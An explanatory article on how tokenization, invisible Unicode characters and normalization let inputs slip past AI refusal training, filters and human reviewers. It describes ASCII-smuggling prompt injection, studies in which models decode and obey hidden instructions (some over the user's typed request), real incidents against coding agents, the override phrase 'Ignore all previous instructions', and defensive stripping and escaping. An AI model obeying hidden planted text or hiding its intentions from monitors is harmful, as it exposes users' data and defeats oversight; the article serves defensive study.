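# Tokenization and Text Normalization as Sources of Alignment and Oversight Failures

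## How text becomes the tokens a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline certain requests. The model works only on numbers, so a separate piece of software, the tokenizer, turns text into a sequence of whole numbers before the model runs and turns the model's output numbers back into text afterwards. This conversion is called tokenization. Some tokenizers also perform text normalization, which rewrites characters that count as equivalent into one agreed form.

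Both steps matter to AI safety because much of the checking happens on text. Developers write example requests and train the model to refuse them, reviewers read transcripts, and filters search messages for forbidden content. The model's behaviour, however, depends on the numbers. Messages that look the same on a screen can contain different characters, and even identical characters can reach a model as different numbers. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) reports that a model can behave differently on prompts that are identical byte for byte.

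A short message is enough to show where the slack comes in. Suppose a user types the single word "thanks" to a chatbot.

### From characters to bytes

The computer stores the word "thanks" as six numbers, one per letter. The Unicode standard, which nearly all modern software uses for text, gives every character a unique number called a code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix U+, so the capital letter A is U+0041 (TechTarget). The letters of "thanks" are U+0074, U+0068, U+0061, U+006E, U+006B and U+0073. Code points range from U+0000 to U+10FFFF (*Unicode overview*, 2025), which allows for about 1.1 million of them. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard, counted 172,848 encoded characters in version 18.0.

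The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, distinguishes characters, whose code points exist only in memory, on disk or in transmission, from glyphs, the shapes that appear on a screen or on paper. A font maps characters to glyphs, but not one to one. The letters "fi" may appear as two shapes or as one joined shape, and what looks like a single accented letter may be stored as two code points. Letters from different scripts have different code points even when they look alike. A person reading rendered text therefore infers the code points, usually correctly, without observing them.

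To store or send the text, software writes the code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes for each character. Unaccented English letters take one byte each, so "thanks" takes six, while the euro sign (U+20AC) takes three. This step loses no information, because the bytes determine the code points exactly.

### What happens before segmentation

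The tokenizer processes the user's six bytes together with the rest of the conversation. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes how this happens in a serving engine, the program that runs a model for many users at once. A front end first assembles the whole conversation into one long string. The tokenizer then processes that string in a fixed order: it picks out the strings that stand for control tokens, normalizes characters if its configuration calls for that, cuts the text into short pieces, and builds tokens inside each piece.

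The chat template specifies how to assemble the string. A language model receives one undivided sequence, so the template wraps each message in markers that show where the developer's instructions stop and the user's message starts. The markers are control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries with their own ids. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such scheme, the harmony format, used for two models that anyone may download. Harmony labels every message with a role, and OpenAI trained the models to rank the roles when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. The format also assigns the model's output to channels, so that software can separate the model's working notes from the answer meant for the user. The model receives the role and channel labels as ids in the same sequence as the message text. For example,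 *HarmonyError*, a post on a forum for the serving program vLLM, reports an error in which the software stopped because it expected harmony's start marker, 200006, and found 200002. A system message's authority depends on reserved ids like these and on the training that taught the model how to treat them.

The tokenizers that Zhang and Cao studied match control tokens before they process other text, and they keep each match whole. If software accidentally splits a control token's string, the tokenizer processes it as ordinary text. Conversely, ordinary text that imitates a control token may be mistaken for structure.

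The next step is normalization, which some tokenizers skip. Hugging Face's *Components*, a documentation page for a widely used tokenizer library, describes it as optional and lists the four standard Unicode forms (NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD) alongside cruder operations such as stripping accents or lowercasing. Zhang and Cao note that the tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, converts text to NFC, while OpenAI's library tiktoken applies no normalizer. NFC leaves "Thanks" unchanged, but if someone has entered "é" as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, Qwen3's tokenizer fuses the two code points into one, while tiktoken leaves them as they are.

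A pre-tokenizer then cuts the text by fixed rules into words, runs of digits, punctuation and white space, and no token may cross a cut. Hugging Face shows the sentence "Hello my friend, how are you?" split into eight pieces, with each space attached to the word after it. As a result, "thanks" at the start of a text and "thanks" after a space become different pieces at this step and later receive different ids.

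### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models build their tokens by byte-pair encoding, or BPE. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes how developers obtain the vocabulary. They split a large body of text into single bytes. A program then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, joins it into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. Each join becomes a merge rule, and rules learned earlier take priority over later ones. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the process stops when the vocabulary reaches the size its designers wanted. A byte-level vocabulary includes all 256 byte values from the start, so the tokenizer can represent any text, byte by byte if necessary.

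To encode a new text, the tokenizer again starts from single bytes and applies the merge rules by priority until none fits. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, merged tokens have ids in the order that tokenizer training created them, so the tokenizer first applies the available merge that produces the token with the lowest id.

1. The tokenizer starts from T, h, i, n, g. Rules exist for joining T and h (giving token 817) and for joining i and n (token 259), among others. The lowest is 259, which gives T, h, in, g.
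2. The pair "in" and "g" makes token 278, lower than any rival. The word is now T, h, ing.
3. Two merges compete for the h. Joining it to the T would give 817, and joining it to "ing" gives 722. The lower number wins, which leaves T, hing.
4. No rule joins "T" to "hing", so the tokenizer stops.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows "Thing" becoming the ids 51 and 722. Most people would rather split the word into "Th" and "ing", but the tokenizer never produces that pair for this word, even though both tokens are in its vocabulary. The tokenizer applies merges in order of priority, which doesn't always give the fewest tokens. The paper also shows GPT-2's tokenizer splitting the made-up word "Thinging" into three tokens (T, hing, ing) when two (Th, inging) would have been enough.

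With "thanks" the same procedure runs to the end and yields a single token, number 27547.

A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary even if they are no use alone. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B forms the fragment "rastructure" as a step in building "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge rule for the fragment caused the tokenizer to split "Infrastructure" into three tokens. The fragment is also a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally.

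Token boundaries also depend on the neighbouring text. Zhang and Cao point out that if one request ends in "pipe" and the next continues it with "line", the tokenizer then processes "pipeline", whose tokens may differ from those for "pipe" followed by those for "line". Adding text at the end can therefore change tokens that the software had already produced.

### From ids to vectors and back

An id such as 27547 is a row number in a table. The row holds a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and the layers of the model compute on these embeddings. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and embeddings of 2,880 numbers each, so the table holds about 579 million numbers. The model uses a second table of the same size to turn its results back into tokens, and the two together account for the 1.16 billion parameters that OpenAI reports for this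 part of the model. Training sets the values in both tables. The id for "thanks" contains no information about the word's letters, so any information about spelling in the embedding or later layers has to come from training.

To generate text, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Software uses these scores to pick one entry, appends its id to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one. The tokenizer converts the ids back to text by looking up each id's bytes, joining them, and decoding them as UTF-8. Some tokens hold only part of a multi-byte character and are unreadable until they are joined with the neighbouring tokens that complete it.

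Encoding any string into tokens and then decoding those tokens returns the original string exactly. Vieira and colleagues make this part of their definition of a tokenizer. A normalizer weakens the guarantee slightly, because decoding then returns the normalized text.

### One text, many token sequences

The guarantee fails when we start from the ids, because different id sequences can decode to the same text. In GPT-2, the single token 27547 decodes to "thanks", but so does the sequence "tha" (12898), "n" (77), "ks" (591). The sequence that the tokenizer normally produces for a text is its canonical tokenization, and every other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. Even "the", which has its own token (1169), has at least two non-canonical forms in GPT-2, "t" plus "he" and "th" plus "e".

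How many are there? A word of n characters has n − 1 gaps between its letters, and a segmentation either cuts at a gap or does not. If every substring is in the vocabulary, all these choices are open and independent, which gives 2^(n−1) segmentations. "Cat" has two gaps and so four segmentations:

- cat
- ca + t
- c + at
- c + a + t

"Thanks" would have 32 segmentations if every substring were in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain only some substrings, so the formula gives an upper limit. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) works through a small case with the vocabulary d, o, g, do and og, in which "dog" has three segmentations instead of four because "dog" itself is not in the vocabulary.

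A recurrence gives the exact number of ways to tokenize a string under a real vocabulary without listing them. Let N(i) be the number of ways to tokenize the first i characters, with N(0) = 1. The last token begins after some earlier position j, so N(i) is the sum of N(j) over every j for which the characters from j + 1 to i form a vocabulary entry. For "cat" with all substrings in the vocabulary, N(0) to N(3) are 1, 1, 2 and 4. Geh and colleagues use a diagram based on the same idea, in which the nodes are positions in the string and the links are tokens. Their paper's one-paragraph abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model.

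Counting the possible tokenizations of a text takes little computation. However, Geh and colleagues prove that finding the most probable one under a model is NP-hard, and that adding up the probability of all of them is #P-hard. No efficient general method is known for either kind of problem. An overseer therefore cannot simply enumerate the encodings of a suspicious sentence and check the model on each.

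Decoding is many-to-one, so the text alone does not determine which tokens the model received. *What Language is This?* (2026) gives the example of "hello", which can be decoded from either "hell" and "o" or "he" and "llo".

How much this matters in practice depends on what produced the ids. If the standard tokenizer did, anyone with a copy of it can recompute them from the text. Anyone who has the ids can also decode them, encode the resulting text, and check whether the same ids return. Vieira and colleagues call this the round-trip test, and a mismatch means that the sequence was non-canonical. The problem arises when the ids came from another source and only the text was kept.

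One such source is the model itself. It emits ids one at a time, and nothing in that process enforces the merge rules. Although its training text was all canonical, Vieira and colleagues note that it still gives every non-canonical sequence some probability, usually a tiny amount. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical form takes nearly all of the probability for short strings, but that the longer the text a model generates, the more likely it is to contain a non-canonical stretch, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Even in English, a non-canonical split is sometimes more likely than the canonical one. Google's Gemma model gave "tongueless" a probability of 0.518 as "tongue" plus "less", against 0.474 for the canonical three-piece split. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports a related effect in a task where models had to replace a given word with another. In some outputs,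 the ids had changed but still decoded to the original word.

Serving software can also change the tokens a model reads. Zhang and Cao replayed 279 requests through fastokens, a fast tokenizer that reuses its earlier work, and 78 of them produced different token ids from the reference tokenizer. Each time, fastokens had split a run of white space that the reference keeps whole, though the decoded text is the same either way. A second program, Gigatoken, made errors in 558 of 41.8 billion encodings. Nearly all of them involved rare characters, which its tables handled according to a newer version of Unicode than the reference used. The differences in both programs were accidental rather than designed to affect behaviour.

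The remaining source is deliberate choice. A person who runs a downloaded model can feed it any token ids. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window controls only the characters, because the service's tokenizer converts them to ids.

### Refusals and monitors

In the last phase of training, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to decline requests for things like illicit advice, to withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), and to follow the ranking of roles in the chat template. The model learns to give high probability to the opening words of a refusal after some token sequences, and no separate rule checks the request. Wolf and colleagues stress that the model's standard training uses canonical tokenization, so its handling of any other encoding depends on how well that training generalizes. They also draw on earlier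 work that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on those activations, can then measure how strong the refusal signal is.

A monitor is any person, program or model that inspects another model's inputs, reasoning or outputs for problems. In a typical arrangement, described in OpenAI's model card, a classifier flagged possible cheating in some tests where models could browse the web, and staff reviewed every flagged case by hand. OpenAI also avoided training directly on the models' written reasoning, because it wanted developers to be able to monitor that reasoning and had found that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Monitors work at different stages of the conversion. A human reviewer reads rendered text, while a keyword filter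 compares code points or bytes. A guard model, which is a trained classifier or language model, often has its own tokenizer, so it may receive different ids from the model it guards. A probe works at a later stage, on activations that the model computes from the embeddings.

None of this would be a problem if models had the property that *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls tokenization invariance: any two token sequences that decode to the same text produce the same output. A reviewer who had the exact text could then ignore the ids. Invariance would not help with messages that merely look alike, since their code points already differ. With "thanks" in GPT-2, the code points agree and the difference begins one stage later:

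| View | Canonical tokenization | A non-canonical tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered text | thanks | thanks |
| Code points | U+0074 U+0068 U+0061 U+006E U+006B U+0073 | U+0074 U+0068 U+0061 U+006E U+006B U+0073 |
| Token ids | 27547 | 12898, 77, 591 |
| Embeddings | one vector, from row 27547 | three vectors, from rows 12898, 77 and 591 |

Refusal training acts on the model through the bottom two rows, while most human review uses the top row. Which of these views do overseers inspect, and does the difference matter?

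## Characters that readers cannot see

Unicode contains several hundred characters that are normally invisible on screen, but software stores, copies and tokenizes them like any others. A reviewer can therefore approve two messages as identical when one of them contains an extra, invisible sentence.

### What the characters are for

Most invisible characters exist to tell software how to draw the visible ones around them.

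Zero-width characters take up no room on the line. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting, which Persian spelling requires inside many words. For instance, it separates the prefix *mi-* from the verb that follows without adding a space. The zero-width joiner makes letters connect. Writers of several Indic scripts use both characters to control whether neighbouring consonants fuse into one shape. The joiner also combines several emoji into one picture, so a woman and a laptop become a woman working at a laptop.

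Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and software usually works out the direction of a passage from its letters. It can get the direction wrong where numbers, punctuation or English words intervene, so writers can set it by hand with invisible direction controls. The same controls can rearrange program code on the screen while the computer still reads it in the stored order. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) explains that swapping segments of a file this way can make code appear to do one thing when it does another.

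A variation selector is a character that determines which version of the preceding character is displayed, such as a plain black heart or a red emoji heart. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) counts 256 of them. A selector after an ordinary letter changes nothing on the screen, but it stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it.

The tag block, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains invisible copies of the printable ASCII characters, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*, Unicode created the block to label the language of a text, dropped the idea, and later tried with little success to use it for regional flags. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales do use it. The Welsh flag, for example, is a black flag emoji followed by invisible tags that spell "gbwls" and a closing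 tag (Microsoft, 2026). The block can spell any other English text too, and security researchers call this use ASCII smuggling.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested how many characters are invisible in practice. They took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. After discarding those that produced a visible shape or disturbed the layout, they had 130 left. The number is approximate because some of the 130 are visible in certain browsers and editors. It also leaves out the variation selectors, which Unicode classes separately.

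### How the characters reach a model

A tokenizer's tokens have to decode to the original string, so it cannot drop a code point just because screens don't display it. If a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer can encode it with one token per byte. A tag character takes four bytes in UTF-8, so it needs at most four tokens.

Li and colleagues ran their 130 characters through ten tokenizers. Only the tokenizer for Google's older T5 model ignored any of them, and it ignored six. GPT-4's tokenizer encoded most of the characters as three tokens each. The results for emoji were similar. About 21% of emoji and 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token.

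Little removes the characters before they get that far. Li and colleagues recovered all 130 characters from posts and pages on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn. They also rebuilt six well-known procedures for cleaning training data. Five removed none of the characters, and the sixth removed seven. The standard Unicode normalization forms also leave them in place. In PDF files, however, only 20 characters survived with one font and 2 with another.

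A model that receives the tokens may still not understand them. To act on a hidden message, it has to work out which letter each character stands for and then treat the resulting sentence as an instruction. The tag block maps characters to letters in a regular way, so a model that saw enough tags in training could learn the mapping much as it learns another alphabet. Other schemes encode each letter as a string of zero-width characters, which takes many more tokens and is harder to recognise. A model that can write and run code can decode either kind with a short program if something prompts it to look for a hidden message.

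### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models get through all of these steps. A CAPTCHA is a test that people pass and machines fail, and this test is the reverse. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each one to give a particular wrong answer. One version of each question encoded the instruction in tag characters, and another encoded it in binary using two zero-width characters.

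The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, gave one of four levels of help:

- no mention of hidden text
- a statement that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- the full decoding rules
- the full decoding rules, with the hidden instruction itself reworded as an open attack ("Ignore all previous instructions")

Every model took the test both with and without a tool for running Python code. Each run had 270 cases, counting both of these settings and the unaltered questions used as a control. Graves graded 8,308 answers from five models. An answer counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

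| Model | Tools off | Tools on | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

These are averages over all levels of help. The two tool columns combine both encodings, and the two encoding columns combine both tool settings.

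The averages do not show how much compliance depended on the hints. With neither tools nor hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, the rate was between 0 and 11%, depending on the model and encoding. Rates were high only when models had both the tool and a partial or full hint. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in the zero-width code. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. The compliant answers typically included code that the model had written to decode the characters.

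Graves takes the hinted results to measure what the models can decode, and the unhinted results to measure how readily they decode it without hints. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page or an email cannot add hints to the system prompt, so the low, unhinted figures apply. The high figures apply when the attacker also controls part of the model's context, such as a tool description.

Graves also reports that the attack wording lowered compliance for Claude Opus 4 (from 32.0% to 23.9%) and GPT-5.2 (from 11.8% to 6.1%) but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 43.7% to 59.6%). The comparison is uneven because models always received the full decoding rules with the attack wording, while the averages for the polite wording appear to include the cases without hints. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the extra help. The decreases for the other two models are more convincing because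 they occurred despite this help.

### Marked assignments

The near-zero result for unhinted models doesn't hold for every model, and the best evidence comes from a benign use of the same technique. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) built a tool that lets teachers add an invisible instruction to an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and submits the reply unread, the submission contains a telltale line. The tool also has the chatbot remind the student to disclose any help from AI. Aiersilan and colleagues want teachers to announce the policy beforehand and to treat a match as a reason for a conversation, since it doesn't prove misconduct.

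Each model was tested in twelve trials with no decoding hints, using the ordinary chat interface for the closed models. Claude 3 to 4, several Gemini versions, Grok 4 Fast and the largest Qwen3 model were rated as producing the line every time. DeepSeek's V3 models produced it in a minority of trials, and the GPT-5 models never did. These ratings also draw on public reports from vendors and security researchers, so they are less exact than they look. In a separate, cleaner experiment in August 2026, which used the vendors' APIs, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash complied in all 18 trials in which the user typed nothing to prevent it.

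Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never complied without a hint in Graves's study, but Claude models score high here. Scoring probably explains part of the gap. Graves's hidden instruction contradicted the visible question, and an answer that included both responses did not count as compliance. The classroom instruction only asked for something extra, which a model can add to a normal reply. Chat products may also supply tools that a direct connection to the model lacks.

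The August experiment also tested how well users can counter hidden instructions using only the chat box. When the user told the model to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text, the line appeared in only 2 of 17 trials. Asking for a clean answer with no reminders or closing line was much less effective. Grok 4.5 still added the line in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six, following the hidden text over the user's typed request. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the user's request every time.

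In a related use of invisible characters, Li and colleagues test whether a model was trained on particular documents. An author hides a two-part mark in documents before publishing them, and later gives a suspect model the first part and checks whether it continues with the second. The method detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had trained on marked documents, with no false positives.

### Incidents and vendors' responses

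Graves recounts an early case from 2024, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that tag characters could carry hidden prompts into Microsoft's assistant Copilot and help leak a user's data through links. Posey (2024), in *Posey's Tips & Tricks*, relays a report that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability.

Invisible text is more dangerous when coding agents read it, because they take in material that strangers can write and may then run commands. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how invisible text in a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) could lead Google's agent Jules to add harmful code. Rehberger had reported the underlying behaviour more than a year earlier, and Google had not corrected it in the model or its programming interface. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in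 Google's Latest IDE*, from the same blog, reports the same problem in a newer Google coding tool and calls Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading such text. Willison (2025) notes that Google lists data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as known issues that it is working to fix. The danger does not depend on how the instruction is hidden. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could steer the Copilot agent in GitHub's online coding environment, a flaw that Microsoft has since patched.

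In 2025, the security company FireTail found that Google's Gemini assistant would act on hidden text in emails and calendar invitations. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google classed the attack as social engineering, meaning the deception of a person, and left responsibility with the user. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* adds that Grok and DeepSeek were also susceptible in FireTail's tests, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Google's classification makes some sense for an assistant that only summarises messages for someone to read, but less for a coding agent, which can act before anyone has been deceived.

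ChatGPT appears to filter its input. When Li and colleagues asked chatbots to repeat text containing each of the 130 characters, DeepSeek returned all of them and ChatGPT returned 32, or 33 when the text came in a file. Unicode assigns 97 characters in the tag block, so a filter on that block alone would leave 33 of the 130 if the test set contained the whole block. Aiersilan and colleagues also infer a filter from the GPT-5 models' lack of response. A filter could also explain GPT-5.2's near-zero compliance with tags in Graves's study, although Graves suspects the tokenizer and used the API, where filtering may differ. Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the lack of response from Mistral's larger models to the tokenizer, but this is doubtful because Mistral's own chatbot repeated all 130 characters in Li and colleagues' test.

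In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 instead read the hidden text, declined to act on it, and told the user what it contained. If models did this reliably, users would learn of attacks that a silent filter would hide from them.

GitHub relies on warnings about hidden characters. GitHub (2025) extended its 2021 warning about direction controls to hidden Unicode text in general, saying that AI in particular may interpret a file differently from how it appears. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) added the warning to the pages that show individual code changes. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives customers code for deleting tag characters and describes a service that can block messages containing them.

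In Microsoft's most recent case, a phishing campaign used invisible tag characters to get past email filters, not to give hidden instructions to an AI. It placed single tag characters inside words such as "funding", so that the recipient read the word normally while a filter searching for that exact string might miss it. In February 2026, Microsoft's detector for tag characters in email went from about 21,000 hits in one day to more than 1.3 million the next, and the heavy traffic lasted about three months. Microsoft's other defences, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. Its system can also take a picture of a message and read the words from the image, so that the filter checks the text as it appears to the recipient.

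### Unusual spaces in ChatGPT's text

Models can also produce odd characters without being asked to. In 2025 Rumi Technologies noticed that longer texts from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models contained narrow no-break spaces (U+202F), which French typography uses before some punctuation marks. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that Rumi took them for a watermark, and that OpenAI told Rumi they were an unintended quirk of large-scale training.

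The explanation is secondhand but plausible. On OpenAI's community forum, a user named Patrik reported the same character in GPT-5's headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose. Some Mac applications displayed it as a gap about a fifth of the normal width, which made the text hard to read. A watermark that readers could see and remove with a single search-and-replace would be a poor one. The character also has its own token in OpenAI's vocabulary, so a model can learn to overuse it as it can any word. Unusual characters in a text are therefore weak evidence that someone meant to hide something.

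### Removing the characters or showing them

Microsoft advises stripping invisible characters before any filter or model reads the text. This works against the tag block whether or not the model can decode it, and a basic filter takes only a few lines of code. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages, found that cleaning both the page code and the Unicode made models follow hidden instructions less often. Cleaning the page code matters because web pages can also hide ordinary letters, for instance by placing them off-screen.

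Filters are easy to get slightly wrong. AWS found that a commonly recommended filter for the programming language Java could delete a hidden character and, in doing so, join two leftover fragments into a new hidden character. AWS's corrected version repeats the deletion until nothing changes. Filters can also miss some kinds of hidden characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, deletes direction controls and the common zero-width characters, but its list of five cleaning steps does not include the tag block or the variation selectors. The last step also inserts a zero-width character to keep untrusted text from breaking out of a quotation.

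Stripping also damages legitimate text. Without its tags, the Welsh flag turns into a plain black one. AWS considers that a minor loss, and for most businesses it probably is. Removing every zero-width character does more harm, because it misspells Persian words, alters some Indic text and breaks emoji into their parts. Graves therefore recommends filters that look for patterns typical of hidden messages. Stripping can also destroy evidence if the system keeps no record of what it deleted. According to Microsoft, tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is a strong warning sign.

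The alternative is to escape each invisible character, replacing it with a visible code such as "U+200B". Reviewers can then see that a character is there, and the original text remains recoverable. Editors that highlight hidden characters, as GitHub recommends, do much the same. However, the codes clutter the text, and a reader of Persian would find them in the middle of ordinary words.

Escaping invisible characters does not protect a model. Li and colleagues point out that when Reddit and LinkedIn convert the characters to escaped form in their page source, all the information stays recoverable. A model that knows the codes, or can run a short program, could still read the hidden message.

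The two methods therefore suit different readers. A careful system would keep the original text, show human reviewers an escaped copy, and give the model a stripped one. Any guard model should also receive the stripped copy, so that it checks the text the model acts on. Stripping can make exceptions based on context. Microsoft's detector does this for tags by excluding the three flags, and a similar rule could allow a joiner between two emoji or a non-joiner between Persian letters. Such rules need updating as new emoji appear, and they must correctly handle the spelling of every language whose speakers use the system.

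## Unicode normalization and what it leaves unchanged

Normalization replaces characters with equivalent ones, rather than deleting them as stripping does, so that equivalent strings match in a plain comparison. Developers often normalize text before a filter checks it. However, Unicode bases equivalence mostly on what a character is and only partly on how it looks, so many disguised strings pass through unchanged.

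### The four forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. For example, software can store é as one code point or as "e" plus a combining accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share an identity but may differ in appearance or behaviour. It links the superscript ⁵ to the ordinary 5, and the full-width Ａ, which is as wide as a Chinese character, to A.

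The letters in the forms' names describe what they do. NFD and NFKD leave characters decomposed into their parts, while NFC and NFKC compose them again afterwards. The K stands for compatibility, because C was already taken. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It decomposes each character as far as possible. NFC and NFD use only canonical mappings, and NFKC and NFKD use compatibility mappings as well.
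2. It sorts the accents and other marks on each letter into a fixed order. A "q" with a dot above and a dot below ends up with the lower dot first, whichever the writer typed first.
3. For NFC and NFKC, it joins letters and marks back into single characters where Unicode provides them, with some exceptions.

Step 3 reverses only canonical decompositions. NFKC therefore splits the joined "ﬁ" into two letters and leaves them separate.

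| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| é as U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| full-width Ａ (U+FF21) | unchanged | unchanged | A (U+0041) | A (U+0041) |
| 2⁵ (U+0032 U+2075) | unchanged | unchanged | 25 | 25 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
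| zero-width space (U+200B) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The Cyrillic а and the Latin a are homoglyphs, meaning they look identical in most fonts, but they belong to different alphabets and normalization does not map one to the other. Normalization also leaves the zero-width space unchanged because that character has no decomposition. However, NFKC replaces the narrow no-break spaces that appeared in ChatGPT's text with ordinary spaces.

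None of the four forms changes ASCII text, and NFC also leaves the accented letters of most Western European languages unchanged if they are already single code points. NFC therefore rarely changes anything. When Zhang and Cao replayed 610 agent conversations, only 11 of the 19,620 later turns contained a character that the normalizer changed.

### Case folding and look-alikes

Unicode defines a stronger operation, NFKC_Casefold, for comparing identifiers such as user names. It applies the compatibility mappings, converts capitals to a common lower-case form, deletes "default ignorable" characters and puts the result into NFC. Programs that don't support default ignorable characters should normally leave them invisible. These characters include the zero-width characters, the variation selectors and the tag block. NFKC_Casefold turns the full-width Ａ into "a" and removes the zero-width space,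 but it doesn't convert the Cyrillic а to a Latin letter.

Detecting look-alikes takes a separate table. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides one, the confusables data, which maps each character to a prototype that stands for its shape. Software uses the table to compute a string's "skeleton". It arranges the characters in display order, converts them to NFD, deletes the default ignorable ones, replaces the rest with their prototypes and applies NFD again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The name "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic.

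A skeleton is useful for comparing strings but hard to read. For instance, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase l, so "11" becomes "ll". The Consortium says that skeletons are not for display and may change between versions of Unicode.

The test also flags many harmless words, because many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words could be spelled with look-alike letters from the other alphabet. Checking for mixed alphabets within a word catches the fake "paypal" but misses "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. Context can help, since a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable in a web address that ends in the Cyrillic .рф but suspicious before .com.

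NFKC and the confusables data also conflict on some characters. Paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* counts 31 conflicts among the table's roughly 6,565 mappings. One is the long s (ſ) of old printing. NFKC turns it into "s", the letter it represents, while the confusables data map it to "f", the letter it resembles. A program that applies both will get different results depending on which it applies first.

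### What current tokenizers do

Few current models use NFKC. Zhang and Cao loaded the configurations of eleven current tokenizers and found that three apply NFC and eight apply no normalization. Six of the eight name no normalizer, and two contain an empty list, which has the same effect. The table compares some well-known models with the defaults of two tokenizer libraries.

| Tokenizer | Unicode normalization | é as two code points | Full-width Ａ |
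|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | NFC | becomes one | stays full-width |
| Llama 3.1 | none | stays two | stays full-width |
| gpt-oss | none | stays two | stays full-width |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none (empty list) | stays two | stays full-width |
| TokenMonster (default) | NFD | stays two | stays full-width |
| SentencePiece (default) | NFKC | becomes one | becomes A |

*SentencePiece* (2018) introduced a widely used tokenizer library that applies NFKC by default, and gave full-width Latin letters in Japanese text as a reason to normalize. Developers can change this setting, so a model that uses the library may not apply NFKC. A "normalizer" listed in a configuration file may not apply it either, since some normalizers only replace spaces with a visible marker.

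NFKC makes it impossible to recover the original text from the tokens. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives the example of a superscript 2 that comes back as an ordinary 2, and recommends reversible tokenizers with no normalization. This matters for a model that edits documents or code, because it has to reproduce exactly the parts it wasn't asked to change.

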